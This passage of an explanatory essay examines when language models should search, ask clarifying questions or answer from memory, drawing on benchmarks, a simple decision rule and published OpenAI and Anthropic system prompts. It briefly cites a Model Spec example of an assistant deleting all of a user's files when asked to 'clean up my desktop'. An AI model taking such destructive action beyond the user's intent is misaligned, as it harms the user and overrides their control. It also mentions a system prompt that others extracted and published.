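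Amani and colleagues conclude from the higher scores in the last column that models are quite good at judging when they don't need to search, but those prompts may have been easier. To find out whether the models were right to skip the search, a tester would also have to make them search on those prompts and see whether the responses improved.

*CIVI* (2026) tested ten models on civic information, which resembles community-fixed terms because local authorities settle the answers and the rules can change after a model's training ends. The models averaged 10.0 percentage points higher when they could search repeatedly than when they answered from memory, while a single retrieval added less than one point. The first search for a word like "bootstrap" may also return results from the wrong field, so the model has to detect the mismatch and search again. Of the seven models that skipped searching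 often enough to assess, six seemed to do so selectively.

Training can make a model search too often or too rarely. *AdaSearch* (2025) examines a search agent with 7 billion parameters whose training rewarded correct final answers. The agent searched on every query, even when it could have answered without searching. The rule predicts this when searches carry no penalty (s = 0), because any improvement then makes a search worthwhile. A developer who wants fewer needless searches has to penalize searching during training.

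Very small models tend to have the opposite problem. According to *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters relied too much on the little it knew and guessed. Copying the behaviour of a much larger model raised its score only from 50.6 to 53.2, because the larger model often skipped searches for things that it knew but the small model didn't. The proposed remedy is to train small models to look up everything essential. That seems sensible for a model whose p is low on most subjects, though it would waste time for a large one.

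### What developers tell their models

Developers also influence these decisions through system prompts, the instructions they place before a conversation. Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat's system prompt, which others had extracted and published. This reduced the number of prompts for which o4-mini ran a search from 634 to 478 of the 1,000. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for only 140 of them with the same instructions, so a well-written instruction can help but can't replace training.

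OpenAI's *introducing the model spec* says that the first version of the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. A 2025 version has the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Stating assumptions is a useful addition because a model that begins "Assuming you mean the statistical method" lets the student correct it without having to answer a question first.

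In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under the spec, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. This is close to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' approach, because both direct the model to the uncertainties that would change what it does.

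Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, and they have changed often. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports that in 2024, the prompts for Anthropic's larger models let Claude warn users that it might be hallucinating about very obscure people, objects or topics. Such a warning is better than nothing, but the user still has to check the answer. By October 2025, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's *system prompts* told the model to search for current news without asking permission. It also warned against overconfident claims about search results "or lack thereof", which is good advice when a search can't find a term.

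*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) quotes a section on when to act and when to ask, which was added to the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. If a request left out minor details, Claude was to make a reasonable attempt rather than interview the user, and if a tool could resolve an ambiguity, it was to try the tool first. Trying the tool first is right when the model doesn't know what a community means by a word. A web search won't reveal which Bootstrap the student wants, but a search of her past conversations might. If those conversations made the model 95% sure that she meant statistics, answering would be worth 0.75, slightly more than asking.

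The November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) drops the section but still requires the model to look for the user's own information before asking about phrases like "my team". The November prompt for a newer model, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), allows at most one question per response and has Claude try to address even an ambiguous query before asking. Claude could follow these instructions by giving the student a sentence on each Bootstrap, then asking which she wants to learn. The instructions would work badly if Claude answered for the likelier sense without mentioning the other.

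The prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 also have detailed instructions on over-the-counter medicines for children, where a small mistake can cause real harm. Claude asks for the child's age and weight if the user has given neither, and searches for the product's official label if it can. If it can't find the label, it refers the parent to the label itself, a pharmacist or a doctor instead of giving a dose from memory. Developers could write similar instructions for unfamiliar medical terms, with the model asking which community uses the term instead of asking for age and weight.

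None of these prompts gives general instructions for unfamiliar terms. The closest instruction, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026), tells Claude to say it doesn't know rather than guess when it has no real basis for a name, figure or fact. One instruction does concern slang, but it forbids Claude to explain coded words that people use to trade child sexual abuse material because a correct explanation would itself do harm.

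Anthropic may give its models other instructions that it doesn't publish. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts for current models are a version used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search, where instructions on looking up terms would matter most. Willison says that no other major AI company publishes its chatbots' system prompts, so outsiders know even less about them.

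### Annoyed users, slow searches and misplaced confidence

Asking more questions annoys people, and a question may not be worth asking when someone only wants to know whether a message was friendly. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' results suggest that a model can get most of the benefit from a few well-chosen questions. People also differ in how much they are willing to explain, so "Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction" examines how to train assistants within the effort that users choose to spend.

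Searches take time, which matters more in a spoken conversation than in a research project. A search can also leave the model more likely to be wrong than before if the only pages about a term come from the person who made it up, as with bixonimania. In that case q is lower than p, so under the rule no search is worth making, but a model can't easily tell in advance that the pages will be bad. If they turn out to lead back to one source, the model can still decline.

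The most serious objection is that the rule depends on p, and models often misjudge how likely they are to be right. In the example of the familiar term, the model answers because it puts p at 0.97. If the true figure is 0.6, it gets −1 when a search would have given 0.3, so it loses 1.3 by being overconfident. A model that makes the opposite mistake, taking a familiar term for an obscure one, searches needlessly and loses only 0.15.

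Because a wrong answer from memory is much worse than an unnecessary search, a model should search even if it is usually right to feel sure. If more than about 10% of the terms it thinks it knows are really like the obscure technique, searching for all of them beats answering all of them from memory. (The break-even point is 0.15 / (0.15 + 1.3).) To apply this, a developer can test the model on a sample of similar terms, such as recent slang or the names of new techniques, and measure how often its confident answers are wrong. This doesn't require a good estimate of p for each term.

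Testing of this kind won't help when the sense the user intends is not among the model's candidates, as with the aardvark called Napoleon. REVOIR chose among only a handful of possible intentions in each conversation. The model may detect the problem if its reading makes little sense, for example if the user says Napoleon got out of the garden again and the model takes Napoleon to be the emperor. It should then ask an open question, such as who Napoleon is, because a choice between the meanings it has already identified would leave out the right one.
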